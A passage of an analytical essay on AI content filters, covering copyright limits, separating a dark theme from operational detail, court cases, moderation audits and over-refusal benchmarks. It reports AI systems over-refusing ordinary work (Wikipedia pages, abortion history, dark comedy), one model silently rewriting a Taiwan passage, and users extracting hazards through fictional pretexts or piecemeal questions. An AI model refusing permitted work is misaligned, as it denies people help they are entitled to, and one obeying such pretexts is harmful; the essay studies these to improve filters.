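Kraftwerk's two-second sample would fall well within the limits. Users who exceed a limit can flag the upload as legally permitted, for instance as parody, and it normally stays online while the copyright owner pursues a complaint. The limits determine only what a machine may block without a person's judgment, not whether an upload is lawful.

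The numbers would be useless for generated video. Clips from Sora 2 often lasted 15 seconds or less, so a rule copied from Germany could have allowed a short video that showed nothing but Pikachu. A generator also redraws a character instead of excerpting a file, so there is no excerpt to measure. The flag is worth borrowing, though. When an output check finds a studio's character, the system could ask what the image is for, deliver it if the answer fits the image, and record both in case the owner objects. German platforms also have to pay authors for parodies, pastiches and presumed minor uses, which is a milder version of the compulsory license that Geddes proposes.

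YouTube's figures on copyright disputes may not settle whether such a flag would be worth the trouble, but they are relevant. Its first copyright transparency report covered January to June 2021, when Content ID, its matching system, made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or about 0.5 percent, and won 60 percent of those disputes. Later reports have shown a similar pattern as the number of claims has grown.

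These figures show that about 2.2 million of the system's claims failed when disputed over six months, but they don't show the overall error rate. If every undisputed claim was correct, only about 0.3 percent of all claims were wrong. If the undisputed claims were wrong as often as the disputed ones, the share was 60 percent. The true rate is surely much nearer the bottom of that range, because people with a good case are more likely to dispute, but the data don't show how near. Some uploaders don't dispute wrong claims because they don't understand the process or fear a penalty. Many have little reason to dispute, since most claims leave the video up and let the copyright owner collect the advertising money.

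An uploader can win a dispute because the claimant gives up or misses the deadline, so even a win doesn't establish fair use. The totals also count parodies together with errors, such as birdsong that the software mistook for a record. Separating these cases requires drawing a sample of claims and examining the works. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield did this for takedown requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). About 4 percent of the requests targeted material that plainly didn't match the work in question, and another 28 percent raised other doubts about their validity, including possible fair use.

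AI refusals don't even have a dispute count. A YouTube uploader can dispute a claim against a finished video, and the claimant must respond by a deadline, but Geddes had only a refusal message and no picture to defend.

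## Applying the distinction to dangerous and sensitive subjects

The refusal of Geddes's Captain America picture may have had nothing to do with copyright. Developers also filter requests about violence, drugs, weapons, sex and self-harm, and these filters can block harmless themes, as the filter that blocked Dracula did.

Copyright's way of dividing a work into layers helps here, but its rule about which layer to restrict has to be turned around.

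### The same layers with the opposite rule

A designer can describe a dangerous subject at several levels of generality, as Learned Hand did with plays. In a murder story, killing a relative for an inheritance is a theme, while the poisoned drink, the hidden body and the suspicious doctor are stock incidents. The most specific level is operational detail. A filter should allow the more general levels, as copyright does, because reading that a character committed murder doesn't make anyone better at it. The filter should act only on specific material near the operational level.

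The two rules conflict at the bottom layer. Copyright protects an author's wording but lets anyone use the method it describes, as with Selden's bookkeeping system, and it would treat a book on making weapons the same way. A hazard filter, which withholds information that could help someone cause harm, has to withhold the method no matter who wrote the explanation.

Someone who restates a manual's method in new words has therefore usually avoided infringement, but the new text is just as useful to a criminal, and so is a translation or a diagram. A filter that matches runs of words would miss all three, and it would also block a historian who quoted a harmless sentence from the manual.

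Merger also has the opposite effect in a hazard filter. In *Morrissey*, the court left the sweepstakes rule unprotected because there were so few ways to write it. Some dangerous passages, such as a list of quantities, can't be written without the operational detail. Copyright leaves them unprotected because protection would extend to the method itself, while a hazard filter withholds them because any rewrite would still contain the method. A hazard filter should therefore look most closely at short, exact, functional text, which is the least likely to be under copyright.

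Scènes à faire carries over better, though for a different reason. A filter can allow stock incidents because everyone already knows them and they give a reader no new ability. But how common something is is only a rough guide to its danger. An invented poison is harmless even though it is rare, and a model can make a real procedure easier to carry out by explaining it and answering questions about it, even if the procedure is already on dozens of websites.

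The reversal doesn't apply to every sensitive subject. With gory or sexual pictures, the developer is usually worried about the depiction itself, so changing the form can solve the problem. For example, a film can imply a love scene instead of showing it. Self-harm raises both concerns, plus a third about how an answer may affect a user at risk.

### A poisoning at a family dinner

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which Clara, who has nursed her rich and spiteful uncle for nine years, poisons him at dinner. The table divides the scene into layers, and the third column shows how copyright would treat each layer if an earlier novel had contained it.

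| Layer | In this scene | Under copyright | In a hazard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Years of dependence turn a carer against the man she looks after | Free | Pass |
| Stock incident | A toast, a glass that nearly reaches the wrong guest, a doctor who asks to see the kitchen | Free | Pass |
| Consequences for the characters | Clara can't stop refilling the other glasses, and a cousin who saw her decides to keep quiet | Protected if specific and original enough | Pass |
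| Operational detail | The choice of substance, the amount, how to get and prepare it, how to escape detection | Free as a method, though its wording may be protected | Withhold |

A copyright filter and a hazard filter treat the last two rows differently. A developer who used the copyright filter to screen for hazards would protect Clara's cousin and let the recipe through.

The scene works without the fourth layer. A model could write, "Clara had measured it twice that morning, and both times she had distrusted her hands." The reader learns that she planned the killing and is frightened. Adding a chemical name and an amount would make the sentence more useful to a poisoner but no more tense. A detective story also needs clues, but these can be about people, such as who poured the wine and who knew the uncle's habits. The author can also invent a poison, as long as it behaves consistently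 throughout the book.

A filter doesn't have to remove every real fact. It can allow the name of a poison, because the name alone doesn't explain how to make or use it. Flaubert names arsenic in *Madame Bovary*, and a filter that blocked the names of poisons would block that novel along with most of the history of forensic medicine.

Some writers will still lose details they want. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh observes that many novelists try to get every detail right even if hardly any readers would notice an error. He also shows how accurate details can be misused. Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal* described a way to get a false passport, and the British politician John Stonehouse, reportedly inspired by it, got one in a dead man's name and faked his own drowning.

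The novelist's request, "Write a poisoning scene," could lead to either version of Clara's sentence, so a filter that reads only the request has to allow both or block both. The filter needs to edit the draft instead, making the method vague and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Instructions in American law

American courts have drawn a similar line between a criminal subject and instructions for the crime. In 1993, James Perry murdered three people for money, using a 130-page manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding the murders. A trial judge dismissed the suit on First Amendment grounds, but the Fourth Circuit revived it in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997).

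Judge Luttig contrasted the manual with "abstract advocacy" of lawbreaking, which the Constitution protects. A person may argue that a law should be broken, or even that violence is morally necessary. But the manual gave step-by-step instructions so complete that, in his view, it was as if the instructor were present at the crime.

The case against Paladin rested on its intent as well as the book's detailed instructions. To get the suit dismissed before a trial, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. In its full opinion, on FindLaw, the court explained that publishers had little to fear from the ruling because the context of almost any book, film or song that depicts a crime would rule out an inference that the publisher meant to help criminals. The court assumed that news reports could never create this kind of liability, however explicit they were.

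A filter can use the court's distinction between a subject and instructions, but the court's reliance on intent is much harder to copy because a developer seldom knows why someone is asking. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, constitutional law casebook editors Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask whether the result would change if the instructions appeared inside a dramatic narrative. The narrative probably would change the publisher's liability, since it would be evidence of a lawful purpose. It should matter much less to a filter, because the instructions still work when a character recites them.

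Volokh thinks the court was wrong to treat the manual as useless to anyone but murderers. Paladin sold about 13,000 copies, and the United States had only about 20,000 homicides in the year the book came out, few of them contract killings. Most of its readers, he suspects, were curious or enjoyed imagining themselves as mercenaries. He would let the government restrict speech that substantially helps people commit crimes in only three situations:

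1. The speaker tells a few people who, the speaker knows, are likely to use it for a crime.
2. The information has virtually no lawful use, as with other people's passwords or social security numbers.
3. The information could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

Volokh is confident about the first exception and more tentative about the other two. An accurate description of a poisoning in a published novel would normally fit none of them. He also considered an exception for criminal details whose only lawful value is entertainment. He found it plausible but rejected it because it would prevent little crime, make authors too cautious and perhaps lead to broader restrictions.

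A private developer may withhold material that the government couldn't punish anyone for publishing, and it has a better reason to do so than a publisher has. A chatbot can answer an individual reader's follow-up questions and correct that reader's mistakes, while a novel gives every reader the same text. Such an exchange is closer to Volokh's first situation, except that the developer usually doesn't know whether the person is likely to commit a crime.

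His most serious challenge to a layered filter comes from nonfiction. If a security researcher reports a flaw only vaguely, the company responsible can deny it. If the report includes the details, other experts can check the claim and tell a journalist whether it is true. Removing the operational layer from Clara's dinner does the novel very little harm, but removing it from a security report may remove the evidence. A developer who wants to serve researchers therefore also has to decide who may receive the details.

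Withholding material also achieves less when it is easy to find. After the lawsuit took the killers' manual off the market, opponents of censorship posted copies online, and by 2005 Volokh could find it with a simple search. A filter does more good by withholding tailored help, such as troubleshooting, than by hiding a fact anyone can look up in an encyclopedia.

### When a violent plot is enough

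Early moderation systems often failed to separate the layers. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that scores text for violence, sexual content, self-harm and other categories. They had two OpenAI models write scripts from 3,309 plot summaries covering all 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular American television shows. They then ran the classifier on those scripts and on 81 real ones.

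| Scripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 17.2% |

Violence was the main reason the classifier flagged scripts. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a rating that means only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children. Crime, horror and science fiction were among the genres it flagged at significantly higher rates. Mystery was the only genre it flagged at a significantly lower rate, perhaps because the murder in a mystery often happens offstage.

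Length partly explains the gap between real and generated scripts. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the chosen prompt produced about 576 in a pilot test, so a real script had roughly twenty times as much text that could trigger the classifier. ChatGPT also sometimes displayed a warning but left the flagged text visible, so not every flag was a refusal. OpenAI has since replaced the system tested. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the successor that September and described it as more accurate.

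Other complaints from the period fit the same pattern. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with language models, one participant couldn't get the model to write any dark material and believed it had taken the request as a sign of suicidal intent. An opinion piece in Time reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini praised the comedian Lenny Bruce for expanding free speech but would not give examples of the routines that had done so.

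The newer systems flag much less, at least for encyclopedic text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, from gun policy to censorship in China, for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They asked language models to repeat each page every two weeks and ran OpenAI's new moderation classifier on the same pages weekly.

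| System | Share of pages refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 may be smaller than it appears. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the page as a reason. If length was the real reason, GPT-4.1 refused only about 1.2 percent of pages for other reasons, almost the same rate as GPT-5. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, because in more than 380 instances GPT-4.1 repeated a page longer than one it had refused for its length.

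The errors also cluster, which the average does not show. Violence accounted for 81.5 percent of the moderation endpoint's flags. The passages flagged for violence included a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and a page on human rights in Turkmenistan, neither of which would help anyone hurt another person. The GPT models sometimes cited copyright as well, although Wikipedia's license lets anyone reproduce its text with attribution.

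In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. The new refusals covered "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the reasons in the model's output included "potentially dangerous procedural details". Dai's team also retested GPT-4.1, whose refusals had risen too. It refused the history page in all 100 attempts and a page on anti-abortion movements in 75, but never refused a control page about skilled workers.

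Those abortion refusals show one way a rule about operational detail can go wrong. An encyclopedia's description of a medical procedure contains steps and doses, but it is *operational* only if it would help someone carry out a harmful act. A classifier that learns to look for steps and quantities will block medicine, cooking and first aid.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the rate rose. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown a connection. Their method is also a limited measure of ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to recite an article. Their refusal rates leave out answers in which the chatbot changed the text without saying so.

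Sensitive subjects are hard to avoid in conversations about mental health, where a patient may need to talk about exactly the things that moderation systems flag. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran systems from OpenAI, Meta and Google on real therapy sessions to measure how much they would flag as undesirable. The researchers warn that guardrails against sensitive topics may limit a model meant to act as a therapist.

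### Training a model to judge its answer

OpenAI changed its safety training in 2025 to put more weight on the model's answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the older approach, which taught a model to either answer or refuse each request. They gave one such model, o3, two requests for the same hazardous information, one in neutral technical language and the other in slightly more suspicious language. It answered the first in full and refused the second, so its decision depended on how the request was worded.

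Safe-completion training starts by showing the model examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational content, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The model then practices, and each answer earns a reward:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a version of Clara's dinner scene with a working recipe might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. The scene with the method left vague might score 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. The model therefore gets the highest reward by writing the scene without the recipe.

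The helpfulness score can also reward an answer that serves the user's broader goals without doing the task. An answer can score highly by doing either well, so a model could earn a good reward by giving a novelist writing advice when it could have written the scene.

### What the developers' rules ask

The reward depends on a written policy that defines *s*. OpenAI publishes its general rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, and it trains models to reason over such written policies before they answer. Under its older policy on wrongdoing, the test was whether a request sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for it. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Graders look for procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive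 data and help with planning. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can give a broad overview of commonly known methods, but nothing more specific.

This is close to the distinction drawn in the example of Clara's dinner. The policy has one exception that depends on the user. If someone states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information it would normally give. Volokh's first situation is based on the same idea.

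The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, but it mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and leaves the model to apply the reasons. This approach suits fiction, where a rule's author can't foresee every plot. A named threshold such as OpenAI's is easier to test, because two reviewers can read a finished scene and compare their answers to one question. The two companies' training may differ less than their documents do. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had already reported that, when training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it preferred answers that were both within policy and more helpful.

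### Results, and the problem of quiet omissions

OpenAI tested safe-completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In one comparison, it trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts, whose purpose was unclear, and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful for benign and dual-use prompts and much more helpful for malicious ones, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

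That last result is less impressive for a novelist than it sounds, because a refusal could gain a point just by adding safety education. A bare refusal scored 1 on the scale, and safety education or general guidance scored 2.

Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful 53 percent of the time and the old one 30 percent. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, which makes their agreement with it more convincing.

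The mistakes that remained were milder too. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 was a stronger model in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the training. OpenAI also designed the method, wrote the policy and ran the tests. The results group prompts by type of harm and by the user's apparent intent, so they don't show how often a crime writer gets a usable scene.

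Dai and colleagues object to the method itself, arguing that summaries can hide violence and historical atrocities, and that a user may not notice an omission as easily as a refusal. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek produced a different text reflecting the Chinese government's position.

This is a good objection to silent omission, but the model can meet it by adding a short note below Clara's scene to explain that it left the method vague on purpose. Researchers are also working on clearer refusals for requests that a model should refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a technique that keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the response toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

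### Editing a picture instead of blocking it

An image system can follow the same approach. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that examines a generated picture and its prompt, writes out its reasoning, and either accepts the picture or produces a safer version. It can repeat this several times. If the illustration of Clara's dinner came out too gory, the system could remove the blood and keep the table, the guests and the fallen glass.

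They compared it with four filters, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate the images. The table gives the false positive rates on OVERT, a prompt set that includes 4,600 prompts that seem harmful but aren't.

| Method | What it does | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LatentGuard | Blocks prompts | 16.75% |
| GuardT2I | Blocks prompts | 0.83% |
| LLaVAGuard | Blocks pictures | 10.47% |
| ImageGuard | Blocks pictures | 31.42% |
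| SafeEditor | Edits pictures | 0.13% |

The worst result came from a filter that checks the output, so checking the output is evidently not enough to prevent over-refusal. What the filter has learned to detect matters at least as much.

SafeEditor's reported figure is flattering because Zhang and colleagues counted a picture as blocked only if the system still rejected it after three rounds of editing. If the system needlessly removed a kitchen knife from a harmless picture and then accepted the result, this didn't count as an error. But the user would still have received an altered picture, which is over-refusal in the broader sense.

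A second test gives some idea of how much editing weakens a picture's match to its prompt. On harmful prompts given to an older generator, SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3 to 94.4 percent, while the CLIP score, which measures that match, fell only from 33.6 to 32.6. PromptGuard, which changes the prompt before the picture is generated, reached 96.9 percent safe pictures, but its CLIP score fell to 25.1. Editing the finished picture therefore kept much more of what the user had asked for but was slightly less safe. GPT-4o made the safety judgments in SafeEditor's training data and also labeled the pictures in the false positive test, so SafeEditor may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's judgments.

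### Fiction as a pretext

People who want dangerous information sometimes ask for it as a story. Yuan and colleagues describe attempts to get around safeguards by first giving a respectable purpose, such as coursework or security research, and then pushing a general discussion toward specifics. A developer who has seen enough of these attempts may conclude that requests for fiction deserve more suspicion than other requests.

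Filtering by layer makes the pretext much less useful. The filter keeps the detail out of the scene whoever is asking, so a liar and an honest writer both get a scene about Clara's nerves, and the system doesn't have to guess which one is asking. It also doesn't need to treat a follow-up request as suspicious in itself, since a writer may ask for ten more drafts with more dread or a slower death. A request to make the method accurate enough to work is different, because the answer would have to include the detail that the filter withholds.

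A fictional pretext can still cause harm, because a check on the output can miss a detail and is more likely to miss one in a long conversation. But refusing all dark fiction would penalize everyone who writes it for a weakness in the check. Improving the check instead would also deal with other pretexts, such as coursework and security research.

### Harmless pieces that add up

A persistent user can also ask for a procedure in parts, none of which seems dangerous. A filter that grades each answer separately might pass all of them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in biology, where general questions that seem benign can lead to highly dangerous content.

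Copyright can protect a combination of elements that nobody owns individually, as in *Metcalf v. Bochco*. *Satava v. Lowry* required the elements to be numerous enough and arranged with enough originality. A hazard filter can likewise judge answers in combination, by checking whether those given over the whole conversation together form a usable procedure.

This reasoning has no natural limit. Almost any chemistry lesson could be a piece of a harmful method, so a filter that blocked every possible piece would block the whole subject again. *Satava* suggests a partial answer, which is to count facts only when they are numerous, specific and fit together. The threshold should also depend on the worst outcome. For the catastrophic harms in Volokh's third situation, a developer can reasonably have the system refuse early and accept that some students will go without an answer. For an ordinary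 crime, the system should refuse only once the pieces clearly form a method.

A filter can combine only the questions it receives. Someone who spreads questions about a dangerous subject across several accounts, or several companies' models, will leave each system with a few innocent-looking fragments. Blocking those fragments for everyone would burden many students and novelists, and the person collecting them could still look up most of them in a library.

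## Setting thresholds and testing for over-refusal

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more people who are collecting a dangerous method piece by piece, but it also turns away more students and novelists. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare violations are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests and should block 1 percent of them, or 10,000. A developer can choose between two filters.

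| | Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5% | Catches 85%, wrongly blocks 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 9,500 | 8,500 |
| Wrong blocks | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Violations missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 63% |

With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the stricter filter wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable requests, or about five for every violation it catches. The looser filter misses 1,000 more violations but wrongly flags 44,550 fewer acceptable requests.

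The catch rate and false positive rate alone don't show this. If half of all requests were violations, 95 percent of the stricter filter's blocks would be correct. A developer who tests a filter on equal numbers of good and bad prompts will see something close to that result, but the share of correct blocks will be lower after release because the public rarely asks for anything forbidden.

### Putting a price on each mistake

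Let *p* be the probability that a request is a violation, *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of a wrong block, and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a missed violation. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>, and allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when the second amount is larger, which is the case when:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

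If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a wrong block, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

The relative harm of a miss and a wrong block can also decide between the two filters in the table. The stricter filter is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 45 times as much harm as a wrong block, because it makes 44,550 more wrong blocks to prevent 1,000 misses. If the two errors are equally harmful, the stricter filter is worse than no filter, because it makes 50,000 mistakes and an unfiltered system would make 10,000.

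The rule requires the probability that a request is a violation, which a classifier's score often doesn't match. Many developers train classifiers on sets in which half the examples are violations. If violations make up only 1 percent of actual requests, the developer has to divide the odds implied by the score by 99. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 percent. If wrongly blocking a request is as harmful as wrongly allowing one, the developer should allow that request. Developers can check the scores by having people review a few hundred requests that scored near 0.9 and count the violations.

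### Different costs for different categories

When a filter misses a drawing of Pikachu, Nintendo can ask for its removal and sue for money. That can be expensive for the developer, but a court can largely repair the harm. Once a filter lets through a working method for making a weapon, nobody can take it back, and the harm may include deaths. That miss might reasonably count as 999 times worse than a wrong block, which puts the cut-off at 0.001.

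A developer who applied a threshold of 0.001 to every category would block a character request with a 1 percent chance of infringing, although 99 out of 100 such requests would be fine. A single threshold of 0.5 would be too permissive, because it would allow a request with a 40 percent chance of yielding a method for making a weapon. The harm from a wrong block also varies, since a nurse who can't get an answer about an overdose loses more than someone who can't get a vampire for a birthday card.

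The cut-off should also depend on what the filter does when a request exceeds it. The cut-off probability can be much lower for steering a picture away from Mario than for refusing to draw the picture, because a mistake harms the user less.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that passes prompts scoring below 0.3 and blocks those scoring 0.9 or more. For prompts in between, the language model writes an answer, and the filter releases it if the answer scores below 0.5. A novelist's poisoning scene would probably fall in this middle band. Because 720 of the 970 test prompts were harmful, the test is better for comparing designs than for estimating how many blocks would be wrong in ordinary use.

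Published error rates can become almost meaningless when the middle band goes to human reviewers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter that looks for malicious instructions hidden in material an AI system reads. In one run, the filter had either a false positive rate of 11.70 percent and a catch rate of 94.77 percent, or rates of 1.51 and 0.80 percent, depending on how the evaluators counted its decisions. Neither pair of rates shows that the filter sent 68.5 percent of all traffic to a reviewer, which would be unworkable for most services. A developer should therefore report how many requests the system allowed, blocked and referred.

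### Building matched pairs

To find out whether a filter responds to a theme or to the restricted element, a tester can write two requests that share the theme and differ only in that element.

| What the pair tests | Should pass | Should be stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Public-domain figure | Mickey Mouse, as drawn in the 1928 cartoon, steering a boat | Mickey Mouse, as drawn in *Fantasia* (1940), steering a boat |
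| Edition of a text | The first book of the *Odyssey* in Samuel Butler's translation of 1900 | The same book in Emily Wilson's translation of 2017 |
| Stock scene | An orphan's first day at a school of magic | The same day, following Rowling's incidents in order |
| Parody | Buzz Lightyear reading a union leaflet, to illustrate an essay mocking *Toy Story* | The same picture, to advertise a toy sale |
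| Operational detail | Clara poisons her uncle, with the method left vague | The same scene, with a method that would work |

A filter that reacts only to the theme treats both prompts in a pair alike, so it gets exactly one right and would score 50 percent if each prompt were scored separately. Testers should count a pair as correct only if the filter handles both prompts correctly, which would give this filter a score of zero.

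The parody pair is unusual because the two pictures could be identical. It tests whether the system considers a stated purpose. A copyright lawyer should label the pair. If lawyers disagree, the developer can report the filter's results on it separately, without counting either result as an error.

The test set needs pairs of finished outputs as well as prompts, because a harmless prompt such as "videogame, plumber" may still produce Mario. One pair could be a picture of Mario and a picture of another plumber in a red cap. Some pairs should stay private, because developers may otherwise train their systems on them.

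### What the public benchmarks found

Four public test sets use this approach or something close to it.

| Test set | Harmless prompts | Harmful counterparts | Who labeled the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200, made by small edits | The researchers wrote both kinds by hand |
| OR-Bench | 80,000, including about 1,000 hard ones | 600 | Three language models voted |
| FalseReject | 16,000, including a test set of 1,100 | None in the test set | Language models, then people for the test set |
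| OVERT (images) | 4,600 | 1,785, rewritten from harmless ones | A language model, with human spot checks |

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) came closest to true matched pairs. It paired "kill a Python process", a routine computing task, with "kill a person". The safe prompts cover ten types, including words with two meanings, fictional settings and historical events. Two people labeled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal.

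Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation), fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Removing the system prompt lowered those rates to 14 and 15.6 percent. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4 percent. Its refusals were concentrated among requests for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and it declined about half of those requests. Röttger and colleagues attribute these errors to models being too sensitive to particular words.

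XSTest soon became too easy for newer models, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the creation of test prompts. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless ones, and a panel of three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The hard subset contains safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused. On that subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8 percent, GPT-4o 6.7 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0 percent.

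The lowest of those rates, Llama's 3 percent, may mostly reflect correct refusals of harmful prompts that were mislabeled as safe. Cui and colleagues give an example in which 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts are harmful. Their panel would accept 864 of the 900 safe prompts and 16 of the harmful ones, so 1.8 percent of the finished set would be mislabeled. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because a prompt that several models refuse is more likely to be harmful.

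*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to write prompts meant to look dangerous but be harmless, and another to judge whether they were unsafe. It kept only prompts that at least one model refused. Human annotators then chose test prompts that a model could answer safely with enough context. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of these, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5 percent. Counting answers that helped while avoiding the unsafe part raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 99.7 percent. This second measure fits dark fiction better, because a scene that keeps the method vague is neither a refusal nor full compliance. But the test set has only harmless prompts, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

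The same researchers ran one group of models on several benchmarks. On average, the models refused 6.2 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1 percent in XSTest and 40.5 percent in FalseReject. An over-refusal rate therefore means little without the name of the benchmark.

### Image generators and the copyright category

*OVERT* is the most useful of the four for copyright because it has a copyright category. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators on 200 harmless prompts in each of its nine categories, and on harmful versions of those prompts. They used only 100 per category for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, which they checked by hand. These are the refusal rates for the copyright prompts.

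| Generator | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 47.0% | 72.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

DALL·E 3 refused far more often in ChatGPT than through the API, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used stricter settings for the general public. Developers have since replaced these generators, but testing a model still doesn't show how every product built on it will behave.

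Across all nine categories, the average refusal rate for harmless prompts ranged from 2.0 percent for Stable Diffusion to 51.7 percent for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. For illegal activities, comparing the paired prompts showed that FLUX and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones, an error that a simple average would have hidden. A request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling was refused, while a request for a realistic picture of smugglers charting their routes was accepted.

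OVERT's copyright labels are less reliable. On every system except DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, a panel of three vision models judged the image harmful for 16.5 to 24.5 percent of the supposedly harmless copyright prompts. Either the labels were too generous, the panel was too strict, or the generators produced protected material that the prompts hadn't requested. The prompt labels alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

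Cheng and colleagues also show how a developer can adapt the test set to a stricter policy, such as allowing only works by authors who have died. That rule would be the wrong test for copyright because protection in many countries lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Novels by someone who died in 2020 are still protected there.

### Why ordinary prompts hide errors

*AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, sent 7,200 prompts to the image generator Flux Pro, which wrongly refused five (0.07 percent). FLUX1.1 Pro, a closely related model, refused 35.9 percent of OVERT's harmless prompts. OVERT used the model's strictest safety setting, which explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the prompts. AtelierEval's prompts were for tasks such as commercial illustration, while OVERT's were designed to come close to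 forbidden subjects.

The two results are compatible. If 0.2 percent of ordinary requests are borderline and a filter refuses 35.9 percent of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate is 0.002 × 0.359, or about 0.07 percent. That looks nearly perfect to the company, but the filter would refuse more than a third of the requests from a crime writer whose requests are all borderline.

Borderline test sets overstate how often filters wrongly refuse requests. OR-Bench's hard prompts, FalseReject and OVERT all contain prompts selected because some model had refused them. These sets are good for comparing filters and finding patterns, but a developer also needs a set of ordinary requests to estimate how often the public is wrongly refused.

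Ordinary prompts can still expose a badly adjusted filter. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran prompt filters on two collections of everyday picture captions. The open-source filter GuardT2I passed only 27 percent of one collection and 52 percent of the other. Commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon passed 96 to 99.85 percent. But the commercial services missed 83 to 97 percent of sexual prompts reworded to avoid detection, while GuardT2I missed 26 percent.

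GuardT2I had done far better in the SafeEditor tests, where it wrongly blocked less than 1 percent of OVERT's borderline prompts. A different cut-off may explain the gap. One such number is not enough reason to choose a filter without testing it on one's own users' requests.

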